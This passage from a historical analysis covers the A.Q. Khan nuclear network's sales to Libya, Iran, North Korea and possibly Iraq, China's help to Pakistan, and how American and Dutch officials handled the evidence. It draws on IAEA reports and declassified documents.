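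The National Security Archive's collection does not settle the question. An American briefing paper from late 1992 expresses concern about China's "continuing activities" with Pakistan's weapons programme, but censors cut much of the paper, and the phrase could refer to many kinds of help. Two well-placed people have made a serious claim about the test, but for now little public evidence supports it.

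At least one of the bombs Pakistan exploded in May 1998 reportedly had a more modern design than the one China had supplied. That would resemble the Soviet programme, which first copied a foreign bomb and tested a better one of its own two years later. Pakistan had about sixteen years between the Chinese drawings and its announced tests, plenty of time to improve the design. It is unclear whether the newer design grew out of the Chinese one, came from the commission's separate work, or involved more foreign help.

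### Whether the gift decided the outcome

American analysts in 1983 thought that Pakistan could build a bomb without China's help, and most of what is known supports them. Pakistan had its own centrifuges, its own design work and a government prepared to accept great hardship. Dennis also doubts that Chinese help sped up the bomb much. But the Post, drawing on Khan's papers, described China's gift as a virtual do-it-yourself kit that significantly sped up the programme.

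China's 50 kilograms of uranium probably did not bring Pakistan's first bomb forward by much. If Khan's dates are right, his laboratory had enough uranium of its own at about the time the first bomb was ready. If Burr is right that Pakistan barely had one weapon in 1987, then something other than a shortage of uranium was holding the programme back, because Pakistan had had enough for two bombs for about five years. The gift could have saved substantial time only if Pakistan was producing uranium much more slowly than Khan claimed.

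The uranium was more valuable as insurance. Zia asked for it because he feared an attack on his nuclear sites. If Israel or India had destroyed the enrichment plant in 1983, Pakistan would still have had material for two bombs, and could have kept making the other parts while it rebuilt the plant. No attack came, so this benefit does not show in the programme's timeline.

The uranium gas from China may have saved Pakistan more time than the enriched uranium did. Khan wrote that Pakistani scientists were struggling to make the gas themselves, and that the Chinese supply let his plant begin producing weapon-grade uranium in 1982. The plant could not have enriched anything without the gas. But Khan had reason to exaggerate the shortage, because Munir Khan's commission was responsible for the plant that made the gas.

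The value of the design is harder to estimate. It may have spared Khan's laboratory years of development, and because it had already been tested, Zia's government was probably more willing to trust a bomb it could not test itself. But if the commission was close to its own workable design in 1982, Pakistan would have had a bomb at nearly the same time without the Chinese drawings, though its leaders might have trusted it less.

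Pakistan's internal records could settle much of this. Dated reports from the commission would show how far its own design had advanced before the Chinese lectures, and whether its designers saw the notes. Production records from Kahuta would show when Pakistan first had enough uranium of its own. Drawings of the bombs tested in 1998 would show how much of the Chinese design remained. Pakistan has no obvious reason to release any of these, so the most likely source of new evidence is the censored part of the 1983 American estimate. The National Security Archive was still trying to obtain that part when it published the rest in 2013.

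## What Libya, Iran and North Korea got from the Khan network

China gave Pakistan a weapon design, but Pakistan's centrifuges were based on plans that Khan stole from Urenco in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan built a worldwide network to buy the equipment Pakistan needed to turn those plans into a plant, and the network later supplied other countries (National Security Archive, 2010). Iran eventually built a large enrichment plant from what it bought and learned. Libya ended up with many centrifuge parts that could not enrich uranium and bomb documents that its scientists had not seriously studied. North Korea also bought centrifuge technology, but its first bomb used plutonium it had made itself.

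### How Pakistan's buyers became sellers

In the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory began moving from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the P-2, a faster machine adapted from a German design. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this left Khan with surplus P-1 parts. He also reportedly ordered twice as many new parts as Pakistan needed. Starting to sell was easy, because he already had stock and suppliers and could export through many of the channels he had used for imports.

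Traces of uranium support this account. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, found particles of highly enriched uranium on equipment in Iran. In 2005 Pakistan sent the agency some centrifuge parts for comparison. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that, according to a Western diplomat, the agency had concluded that the uranium seemed to have come from Pakistan on the imported equipment. New parts from an ordinary factory would not carry such particles, so some of what Iran bought had probably been in or near a working enrichment plant.

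The network later expanded beyond supplying surplus parts. Libya's centrifuge know-how came from one source, but middlemen coordinated the orders and arranged for companies and other suppliers in 13 countries to make and ship the equipment, so no single supplier had to provide a whole machine. But one missing kind of part could leave a customer without a working machine, even if nearly everything else had arrived.

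People still dispute whether the Khan network was a private business. Yourish and D'Souza, in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*, reported that Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 to helping North Korea, Libya and Iran, and that President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him shortly afterward. Khan later withdrew his claim that he alone was responsible. Pakistan's government rejected his new account, but Fox News (2015) reported that experts thought such a network would have been very hard to run without some involvement from Pakistan's security services.

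A Congressional Research Service report (2006) contains evidence of both private profit and official involvement. A Pakistani investigation in 2000 reportedly found large sums in the personal bank accounts of scientists at Khan's laboratory, which suggests private profit. But that summer the government published a procedure for exporting nuclear goods, including gas centrifuges, and then retracted it. Its export rules also exempted agencies under the defence ministry. Khan may have run a business for his own gain while some officials protected it or chose to ignore it.

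### Libya bought most of a programme

Libya's purchases are the best documented, because Muammar Gaddafi's government renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and let inspectors in. The inspectors interviewed Libyan scientists and members of the network, took samples from equipment, and reviewed shipping and payment records. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) presents their conclusions. The agency calls a Libyan statement "consistent" with its findings when the evidence supports it, and "not inconsistent" when there is too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible to contradict it.

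Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of processed uranium ore from Niger between 1978 and 1981, long before it had any way to enrich it. From the early 1980s a foreign expert helped Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but when he left in 1992 they still had none that worked. Expert help may therefore be of little use without enough capable people to train.

Khan made his first offer in January 1984. He told a senior Libyan official what producing bomb material would involve and offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology. Libya turned him down because the official thought the country lacked the industry and trained people.

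Libya changed its mind a few years later and, in meetings with Khan between 1989 and 1991, agreed to buy P-1 technology. (The IAEA's reports on Libya call the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges L-1 and L-2.) Some drawings and parts arrived in January 1991, but no complete machine, and the Libyans felt that Khan's information was not worth what they had paid. A scientific committee began evaluating the drawings in February. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

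Libya did not tell the inspectors about these early dealings until 2007, after members of the network had revealed them. It is also unclear why the deal failed. Crail writes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that Libya opted out because it thought it was getting poor value, but Libya told the IAEA that the embargo, among other things, had prevented it from carrying out the agreement. If Crail is right, Libya was more careful about what it bought than its later purchases suggest.

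Libya went back to the network in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Khan still dealt with Libya in person. According to Dawn, Musharraf later confirmed that Khan had travelled to Mali three times between 1998 and 2000 to meet Libyan officials.

Libya first tested a single P-1 successfully in October 2000. It then started to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. Even the largest cascade would have been far too small for a bomb programme, which needs thousands of machines.

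Libya received two P-2 centrifuges in September 2000 and ordered 5,000 more, later raising the order to 10,000, along with the other equipment for an enrichment plant. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, but they did not include the rotating parts, without which the centrifuges could not enrich uranium. Libya gave up its programme a year later, and it is impossible to know whether the missing parts would have come.

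An enrichment plant would also have needed uranium in the form of a gas, which Libya could not make from its ore. Libya had bought a conversion plant from a Japanese company in 1986, but that plant was not designed to produce the gas, and Libya never ran it. The network supplied about two tonnes of the gas in 2000 and 2001, after the Libyans had discussed buying 20. American officials later said this gas came from North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*. The IAEA worked out how the gas cylinders had travelled to Libya but could not confirm where the uranium came from.

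The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* cites one expert who thought Libya had bought something close to a "turn-key" enrichment system. That describes what Libya had ordered better than what was in the warehouses at the end of 2003.

### The bomb documents in Libya

In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reports that Libya later handed them over in two plastic shopping bags from an Islamabad tailor. Some of the papers were in good condition and others were smudged copies of copies. One weapons expert who had read them thought they resembled what workers would use on a factory floor. Groves expected this kind of document, closer to workshop notes than to a sketch, to save a newcomer the most time.

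A few key parts of the design were missing. Some investigators thought the missing papers might have been lost, or that the sellers were withholding them until Libya paid more. Others thought the design documents were a free extra for a customer who was spending heavily on enrichment equipment. The Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not seriously studied the documents and did not know anything was missing.

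Libya said it had never worked on a weapon. To check this, IAEA inspectors visited military research institutes and workshops, including some in the missile programme. They concluded that Libya was not capable of designing or making nuclear weapon components, and they found no sign that it had tried.

The agency said only that Libya's denial was "not inconsistent" with the evidence, because the programme had lasted two decades, mostly in secret, and few records survived. But inspectors could see for themselves what Libya's workshops were able to make. Libya also had no way of producing fissile material, so even a complete set of papers would not have given it a bomb.

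### Iran complained about the parts

Iran turned to the black market after other suppliers had failed it. Before the 1979 revolution, it had signed contracts worth about $10 billion for nuclear power and related services with companies and agencies in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. These contracts went unfulfilled after the revolution, and most of Iran's attempts to find new suppliers were unsuccessful. Iran told inspectors that it decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology illicitly. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about the purchase on 28 February 1987, and the prime minister endorsed it five days later.

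The seller's offer that year was a single handwritten page. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists what was on it:

- a disassembled centrifuge, with drawings and specifications for making more
- drawings and calculations for a complete plant
- materials for 2,000 machines
- workshop equipment
- equipment for turning enriched uranium back into metal and casting it

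Iran said it received only drawings, specifications and some parts from one or two centrifuges, and that it bought other items on the list directly from other suppliers. In 2005, Goldschmidt told the agency's board that the page did not make entirely clear what the sellers were offering (*Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*). In 2007, the agency concluded that Iran's account of its 1987 purchase was consistent with what it had learned from members of the network and from its own investigation.

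Iran did little with the purchase at first. It said that until 1993 it assigned only three researchers to the work and did not ask the network for help with technical problems. Iran claims that the network approached an Iranian company with a new offer in 1993. The IAEA could not confirm who had approached whom, but it concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the equipment Iran received between 1994 and 1996.

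Many of the parts were bad. Between 1996 and 1999 Iranian officials met the middlemen up to ten times to complain and to ask how to get the machines to run. To make up for the poor parts, the network gave Iran a full set of general drawings for the P-2 at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Members of the network confirmed this. Iran said it did not use the drawings until 2002 because its engineers could not yet make such a machine. The agency found no credible evidence that Iran had acquired P-2 centrifuges or parts in those years.

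Iran successfully tested P-1 centrifuges at the end of the 1990s, about twelve years after it received its first drawings, and decided to build a plant at Natanz. By 3 November 2007 it had installed 18 cascades of 164 machines there, 2,952 in all, and had fed uranium gas into every cascade. Inspectors had measured enrichment of at most 4 percent, enough for power-station fuel but far too low for a bomb. The plant was also processing less gas than inspectors expected for its design. But it worked, so Iran had already overcome most of the difficulty of making bomb material.

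### The uranium-metal document

Iran's papers from the network included a 15-page document about turning enriched uranium gas into metal and shaping the metal into hemispheres. The IAEA learned of it in 2005 and got a copy in November 2007. The document caused alarm because shaped uranium metal is a central part of a uranium bomb. Iran said it had not asked for the document.

Iran could be telling the truth. A seller who hoped to sell casting equipment had good reason to include some papers about casting, and the network may have given Libya its bomb documents for the same reason. But the 1987 offer listed casting equipment, so Iran at least knew that the network was selling more than centrifuges. Iran also kept the document to itself for many years, whether or not it had asked for it. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Questions persist on Iran's nuclear plans* argued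 that Iran should have told the agency about it immediately.

The network may have given Iran more than this. In 2007 one of its members told the IAEA that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive. According to the Arms Control Association, the agency said in 2011 it was concerned that this information might be more advanced than Libya's. The agency also knew that the uranium-metal document belonged to a larger package that included a bomb design. But none of this proves that Iran received the rest of the package, and the public case that it did depends heavily on that one member's account.

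In its final assessment in December 2015, the agency found that Iran had coordinated a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and had continued some of them until 2009, according to the text in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. None of the activities went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The agency found no activity that it could trace directly to the uranium-metal document or to design information from the network.

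Iran therefore did some work toward a bomb, but apparently did not base it on anything Khan had sold. This conclusion calls for caution because Iran had made extensive changes at a military site that the inspectors wanted to examine, and the agency said these changes seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran had probably done far more weapons work than the agency described.

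### North Korea already had plutonium

North Korea was producing plutonium rapidly in the mid-1980s, long before its main dealings with Khan. It froze that programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States. The Congressional Research Service points out that enriched uranium offered a way around the agreement, which had focused on plutonium, and that a centrifuge plant is harder to spot by satellite than a reactor.

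Nobody has published a reliable list of what North Korea bought. SpaceWar's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* reported in 2005 that Musharraf estimated Khan had supplied probably a dozen centrifuges, after Pakistani officials had questioned Khan for two years. A Pakistani official reportedly said that North Korea also ordered P-1 parts between 1997 and 2000, and a Japanese report mentioned 2,000 to 3,000 rotors. Arms Control Wonk's *Musharraf On Khan & North Korea* quotes a press account of a classified American report, which said that Khan's laboratory also sent uranium gas and that North Korea got centrifuge parts from some of the same factories and middlemen that supplied Libya. The public record does not show whether a dozen centrifuges or several thousand rotors is closer to the truth.

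Musharraf said the centrifuges alone were not enough to help North Korea develop nuclear weapons. American officials replied that North Korea could have copied them and built its own, according to VOA. Both could be right, because a dozen centrifuges produce very little enriched uranium, but competent engineers can use them as models for building more.

How North Korea paid is also uncertain. In the 1990s, when Pakistan was short of foreign currency, it acquired North Korean missiles that could reach major Indian cities. Robert Nelson of the Council on Foreign Relations says Pakistan paid for them with nuclear technology, and the classified report apparently described a two-way trade. Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid money for everything and had exchanged no knowledge or equipment. Khan claimed that the army had known about and supervised the transfer of centrifuges, but a Pakistani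 official denied both, AFP reported.

Pakistan's shortage of money makes a barter of centrifuges for missiles plausible but doesn't prove one. Khan reportedly visited North Korea 13 times, and his laboratory handled the missile work. The government could have paid cash for the missiles while Khan sold centrifuges on his own account, using contacts and flights from the missile deal. Payment records might show which happened, but neither country has published them.

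In 2002 the CIA estimated that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In 2006 few observers believed that it had a working plant. North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, used plutonium, though enriched uranium could later help it build more bombs. By December 2010 its centrifuge plant was public knowledge, according to the National Security Archive.

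No public evidence shows that North Korea received a weapon design from the network. People suspect it did mainly because Libya received one, and North Korea, which had missiles to carry such a weapon, was a better customer. When the New York Times asked Musharraf whether Khan had given North Korea the same design, he said he didn't know and that there was no evidence Khan had passed designs to others. Many experts believe North Korea's 2006 explosion was smaller than intended, which might suggest that it lacked a proven design. But Libya's documents were for a uranium bomb, so North Korea could have received them and still lacked a ready-made plutonium design.

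### The offer to Iraq

The network may have tried to sell a weapon design as early as 1990. *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) examines papers that UN inspectors found in 1995 on a farm belonging to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. In a memo dated 6 October 1990, Iraqi intelligence officers described a meeting with a middleman who said he represented Khan. The middleman had offered bomb designs, help with enriching uranium and building a weapon, and materials from Western Europe, for $5 million up front and a ten percent commission on the materials.

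Iraq's weapon scientists suspected a sting. They advised the intelligence service to ask for a sample, but former leaders of the programme later said none arrived. Iraq was occupying Kuwait at the time, and the Gulf War began about three months after the memo, so the sale may have failed simply because the two sides ran out of time.

The papers may not be genuine. The IAEA investigated for years but had not settled the question when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making any offer. The bomb documents found in Libya made the story more believable because they showed that the network had a design to pass on, but they did not prove that the Iraqi papers were genuine.

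If the offer was real, its terms suggest that the design was partly a way to attract a customer. The commission would have exceeded the initial payment once Iraq had spent more than $50 million on materials, which a programme that needed thousands of centrifuges might well have done. The Iraqi scientists' suspicion also shows a weakness of black-market designs. Unlike Pakistan, which got its drawings from China, Iraq could not tell whether the middleman was offering a tested design, a fake or a trap.

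### Why the results differed

| Buyer | What it bought | What was missing | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more, many P-2 parts, about two tonnes of uranium gas, weapon documents | Rotating parts for the P-2, some of the weapon documents, its own supply of uranium gas, skilled staff | No complete cascade, no enriched uranium and no weapon work that inspectors could find |
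| Iran | P-1 parts and drawings, P-2 drawings, the uranium-metal document | Much of the 1987 offer, and parts of good quality | 2,952 centrifuges at Natanz by November 2007, but no bomb |
| North Korea | About a dozen centrifuges by Musharraf's count, and reportedly more parts and uranium gas | Unknown, because there is no reliable list | A centrifuge plant that became public in 2010, after a first test with plutonium in 2006 |

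Better engineers partly explain why Iran got more from the network than Libya did, but the gap looks smaller when the two programs are compared at the same age. Libya stopped nearly 13 years after it received its first drawings from the network. Iran's program reached that age in about 2000, when it had only recently shown that its P-1 centrifuges could run and had not yet built its plant. If Iran had given up then, its purchases might have looked almost as wasteful as Libya's.

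The quality of the goods doesn't explain the difference either. Iran received the equipment that Libya had ordered but never got, and many of the parts were poor. Iran succeeded with goods at least as bad as Libya's, though only after several more years of work.

Iran spent much of those years learning to make centrifuges itself. It tried to produce parts at home from the start, and later brought in a university and a group of workshops, most of them part of military industry. Libya bought a machine workshop in 2001, but it mainly planned to import parts for 10,000 centrifuges. A country that can make its own parts can replace those that are defective or never arrive, which Libya could not do when the rotating parts failed to come.

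Iran also produced its own uranium gas without Khan's help, using conversion technology it had acquired from China. It made about 266 tonnes between March 2004 and November 2007, compared with the roughly two tonnes that Libya bought from smugglers.

Buyers with skilled staff can also get more from a dishonest or careless seller. Iran's engineers knew enough to recognise bad parts and ask technical questions, and they received the P-2 drawings as compensation. The Libyan scientists did not notice that pages were missing from their bomb documents. The contrast is a little unfair, because the scientists had barely looked at the papers and Libyan officials had recognised in 1991 that they were paying too much.

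Even in Iran, the stolen design may have hindered as well as helped, as Montgomery argues it did in Pakistan. Iran took about twelve years to get the P-1 running, twice as long as Kemp estimates Pakistan took. But Iran had only three researchers on the project for the first six years, so it would probably have been slow with any machine.

North Korea needed the network least. It had its own plutonium, so it did not need centrifuges for its first bomb. It was also good at copying, and had learned to build and export its own missiles by taking apart Soviet ones. By Musharraf's count it received fewer assembled centrifuges than Libya, but of the two only North Korea ended up with an enrichment plant.

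Weapon designs also had little to do with how far each buyer got. Libya is the only one known to have received bomb documents, and it did nothing with them. Iran did weapons research that inspectors could not trace to the network. North Korea tested a bomb, but the public record does not show that it got a design from Khan. This is fairly strong evidence that smuggled designs did not determine which buyers succeeded. But Libya is also the only buyer that opened its programme fully to inspectors. Iran disclosed its papers slowly and in part, and North Korea expelled its inspectors, so either could have similar documents that no outsider has seen.

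## What governments knew and whether they could have stopped the transfers

Western governments eventually found out about most of these transfers but stopped very few of them. One explanation is that they found out too late, in which case better intelligence might have helped them stop the transfers. Another is that officials knew enough to act but put other aims first, such as supporting an ally or protecting a source. More information would then have made little difference.

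### Los Alamos caught no spies

General Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read mail, but Wellerstein notes that they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos during the war. The spies were hard to spot because they were mostly doing their normal jobs. Fuchs worked so hard that his colleagues were astonished to learn he was a spy. Security officers watched both the weapon scientists and Soviet diplomats, so a meeting between a scientist and a diplomat would have stood out. The spies instead gave their papers to couriers such as Harry Gold, an inconspicuous man whom nobody had reason to follow.

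A Soviet mistake exposed Fuchs. Wartime Soviet cables used a cipher that should have been unbreakable, but Moscow had reused some of the keys. American codebreakers slowly recovered parts of the messages after the war, and in 1949 these led the FBI to Fuchs, who had left Los Alamos three years earlier. He confessed in Britain in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. Gold told the FBI everything he knew after he was caught.

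By the 1950s the FBI also had a good idea of what Theodore Hall had done, but it never charged him. Hall had used a different courier, so Gold could not testify against him. The government also wanted to keep the codebreaking secret, which made the cables hard to use in court. That aim helped protect Hall from prosecution, but only after his information had reached Moscow.

Stricter screening might have kept Fuchs out. He had been an open Communist as a student in Germany, and a background check could have found this. But rejecting him would have deprived the laboratory of a capable physicist during the war. Stricter screening also might not have stopped Hall, who was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets. Of all the transfers, this one best fits the view that nobody noticed in time.

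### When Washington learned of China's help

According to the National Security Archive, American analysts predicted in August 1974 that Pakistan would not have a bomb before 1980, and even then only with "extensive foreign assistance". But until 1978 they looked for the wrong kind of assistance, assuming that Pakistan would make plutonium in a plant it was trying to buy from France. They thought that a country was "highly unlikely" to build a secret centrifuge plant without their noticing some sign of it. They got a sign only in 1978, when British customs officials noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases.

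Washington was also slow to learn that China was helping with Pakistan's weapon. The National Security Archive lists Chinese help in 1977 with projects related to nuclear weapons. That entry is based on a memo from Secretary of State Cyrus Vance about fuel services and technical help for a power reactor in Karachi. Vance was worried because the reactor's used fuel could later supply plutonium, but the memo is not evidence that China had handed over a weapon design.

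Other declassified documents, many of them in Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, show how the American view changed.

| Date | What American officials believed or heard |
|---|---|
| September 1979 | A senior arms-control official doubts that China is doing anything to help Pakistan's weapons programme |
| June 1981 | Pakistan can probably already make a workable device, but is unlikely to have enough material for a test until 1983 |
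| June 1982 | New evidence, apparently from British intelligence, points to "significant" Chinese help, at least with weapon design |
| December 1982 | Chinese officials refuse to give an "unequivocal answer" about whether they are helping Pakistan build a bomb |
| June 1983 | The State Department has "unambiguous evidence" of a Pakistani weapons programme, and believes China has helped with fissile material and possibly with the design |
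| December 1985 | An intelligence source claims that Pakistan built a weapon in early October with Chinese help |

Until 1982, officials could truthfully say they were unsure about China's help to Pakistan. After that, they could still be unsure about the details of that help, but they had little reason to doubt what Pakistan was trying to do.

They did misjudge Pakistan's progress. A July 1982 estimate that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986 was highly exaggerated, according to Burr. They may also have misread who was helping whom. The State Department's 1983 paper, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), said Pakistan had "sought help" from China with enrichment technology, but Khan later said that Pakistan had taught China about centrifuges.

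If the June 1981 estimate was right, though, Pakistan's designers were ahead of its enrichment plant before the date Khan gave for the Chinese drawings. That would be further evidence that Pakistan was not waiting for the design.

The public learned much less. Newsweek reported on China's help in December 1982, and Pakistan denied the story. The CIA released none of its own information on the subject until April 2013, when Burr published heavily censored versions of the agency's 1979 review and January 1983 estimate. According to the Deccan Chronicle, papers released later show that State Department analysts had wondered in the 1960s whether China might help Pakistan get a bomb, but thought China had limited resources.

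### Why the Afghan war came first

By the time the evidence was strong, the United States needed Pakistan, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and American aid to the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan. Within weeks of the invasion, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Deng Xiaoping that the United States would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being and concentrate on strengthening Pakistan. Deng claimed that China opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme, but advised the Americans not to raise it with the Pakistanis.

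In July 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see General Zia in secret. Walters told Zia the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" that Pakistan had given purchasing agents abroad designs for weapon parts so they could have the parts made. Zia denied it. The next day he told Walters the American information must be right, but his written reply to Reagan called it a "total fabrication". Walters decided that Zia either did not know what his agents were doing or was a "superb and patriotic liar".

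Walters went back in October because Pakistan was still trying to buy nuclear equipment, and showed Zia drawings of Chinese-influenced weapon designs that American intelligence had obtained. Zia gave his word of honour that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear weapon. In November Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his promises. Shultz also worried that Pakistan might pass nuclear technology to "unstable Arab countries". Khan made his first offer to Libya a little over a year later.

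The aid continued, and American law gave officials a reason not to press Pakistan too hard for the truth, since an honest answer would have made it impossible to assure Congress that Pakistan was not developing a bomb. In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted the president to certify each year that Pakistan neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The White House and its supporters won a weaker requirement, under which the president had to certify only that Pakistan did not have one. Reagan did so in 1986. In July 1987 American customs officers arrested a man trying to buy supplies for Khan's enrichment plant, and a court convicted him later that year. Reagan still renewed the certification.

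Washington was similarly patient with China, partly for commercial reasons. In a December 1982 cable, the American embassy in Beijing reported suspicions that China was giving Pakistan weapons-related knowledge. The embassy also noted that American companies could win billions of dollars in Chinese reactor contracts, and it recommended closer nuclear cooperation as a way to influence China. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said at a White House banquet that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. Chinese officials privately agreed that his statement also applied to the future, but the Americans never got that in writing. The two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985. Congress then blocked reactor sales until a president certified China's conduct, and none did so until 1997.

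These documents strongly support the view that governments knew what was happening and had other priorities, but they don't prove that Washington could have stopped Pakistan by making nonproliferation its first priority.

In June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms-control agency, wrote that Pakistan's president, Zia, had "lied to us again" about enrichment, and that Reagan should make him choose between enrichment and American aid. Adelman admitted that Zia might refuse, but thought the aid and arms were valuable enough that he might give in. The State Department only hinted that certifying Pakistan for aid would be difficult.

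The record from other years suggests Zia would have refused. The Carter administration cut aid to Pakistan in 1977, restored it in 1978 and cut it again in 1979, and Pakistan kept building its enrichment plant. Pakistan's foreign minister said his country had an "unfettered right" to do as it wished. In late 1979, an American envoy asked Britain, France, the Netherlands and West Germany to take a harder line, but found little enthusiasm. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush refused to certify that Pakistan had no bomb, which stopped military and economic aid, but Pakistan continued its nuclear program.

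But none of these cuts tested Adelman's proposal. The aid Carter withheld was small compared with what Zia received in the 1980s, and by 1990 Pakistan had already made several weapon cores. Pressure on suppliers had worked at least once, when France backed out of selling the plutonium plant. American officials thought export controls could delay Pakistan even if they could not stop it.

By 1979 Washington was in practice seeking a promise that Pakistan would neither test a weapon nor transfer the technology, a narrower aim than preventing a Pakistani bomb. Reagan repeated both conditions to Zia in December 1982. Pakistan held no announced test until 1998, so the aid may have encouraged some restraint on testing. It did not prevent transfers, since Khan's network was selling to Iran by 1987.

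### The Dutch chance to stop Khan

The Netherlands could have acted earlier and with much less diplomatic damage. Khan worked from May 1972 to December 1975 for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did work for Urenco. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a Dutch interior ministry memo, reviews the surviving evidence on Frits Veerman, a technical photographer who worked with Khan and tried to warn about him. In mid-1975 Khan asked Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year to report his suspicions of a foreign colleague, and called again when nothing seemed to happen. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

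Veerman described his suspicions in detail in September 1976, at a meeting that an officer of the Dutch security service attended. But Khan had left the Netherlands about nine months earlier. In 1977 Veerman showed FDO's managers a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. Veerman later told the security service that one manager had thought it better to burn the letter. FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, and in 2020 the Dutch authority for whistleblowers found that his warnings had probably contributed to his dismissal.

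The National Security Archive says the Dutch government may have had the best chance to stop Khan in 1975, when it suspected he was a spy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, FDO moved him away from enrichment work that October. By then he had spent 16 days with unsupervised access to the more advanced German designs. The move limited what else he could learn at work, but it did not stop him from taking what he already had to Pakistan.

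Ruud Lubbers, Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to detain Khan. He said the Americans wanted to learn more about what Khan was doing and thought blocking his access to Urenco would be enough (Expatica, *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go*, 2005). Lubbers said that he raised the case again in the mid-1980s because ten years of watching had brought no obvious breakthrough, and that the Americans again asked him not to act. He also said the Dutch security service had asked his ministry to leave Khan alone in 1975, according to Rediff (2005), which reported that the US State Department declined to comment.

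Khan's move to other work fits Lubbers's account, and the Carnegie Endowment's chronology also says American intelligence twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. But the chronology dates these interventions to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan no longer worked in the Netherlands. Lubbers was speaking thirty years later about a decision that made his government look bad, so he had reason to put some of the blame on the Americans.

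The declassified American record is also hard to reconcile with what Lubbers said about 1975. Pakistan's centrifuge project surprised CIA analysts in 1978, which it should not have done if the agency was already watching Khan in 1975 because of centrifuges. The officers watching Khan may not have told the analysts, or may not have realised what Khan had taken. Lubbers may also have confused the dates. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

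Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the affair, doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan just by taking Veerman seriously, but thinks better work by the security service might have stopped him. Even an arrest in 1975 might have come too late to recover everything, because Pakistan had already started buying parts from Urenco's suppliers that August.

After Khan left the Netherlands, the Dutch government could do less to stop him, and it did not tell parliament everything it knew. A secret official report of 1979 found that he had obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge design. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the version that parliament received did not mention this. Prosecutors announced an investigation in 1981 but issued no arrest warrant because they thought extradition was impossible. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was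 later overturned on a technicality. He visited the Netherlands in 1992 against the government's wishes, according to VPRO Argos' *Rol Nederland bij ontwikkeling atoombom Midden-Oosten*.

By 2005 his criminal file had disappeared, possibly because officials had destroyed it under the normal rules. In January 2006 a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, complained that it had taken a year to get the government's reports on the affair.

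### Watching the network, and the BBC China

American and British intelligence later watched Khan's sales network in much the way Lubbers described. Expatica notes that evidence of Khan's illicit dealings was mounting by 2001, but the public did not hear of it until 2004. The agencies waited because, if they had acted against one supplier early, the others could have hidden their stock and found new customers, and investigators would have lost their best way of learning who those customers were.

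Waiting also had a drawback, because Libya received its weapon documents and its largest shipments of centrifuge parts after the evidence had begun to mount. Neither government has published a full account of what its agents knew and when, so it is unclear which deliveries they could have prevented. The weapon documents are the clearest case where waiting may have done lasting damage, because seizing machines in a later raid could not undo the copying of papers.

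In October 2003 the United States and Britain learned through their surveillance that the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, was carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. The owner agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where officials removed the cargo. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

People who think the seizure caused the announcement point to the timing. Libya had been discussing its weapons with British and American officials for months but had not shown them its nuclear sites. After the seizure it could no longer plausibly deny that it was trying to enrich uranium, and it let in a team of American and British experts within weeks.

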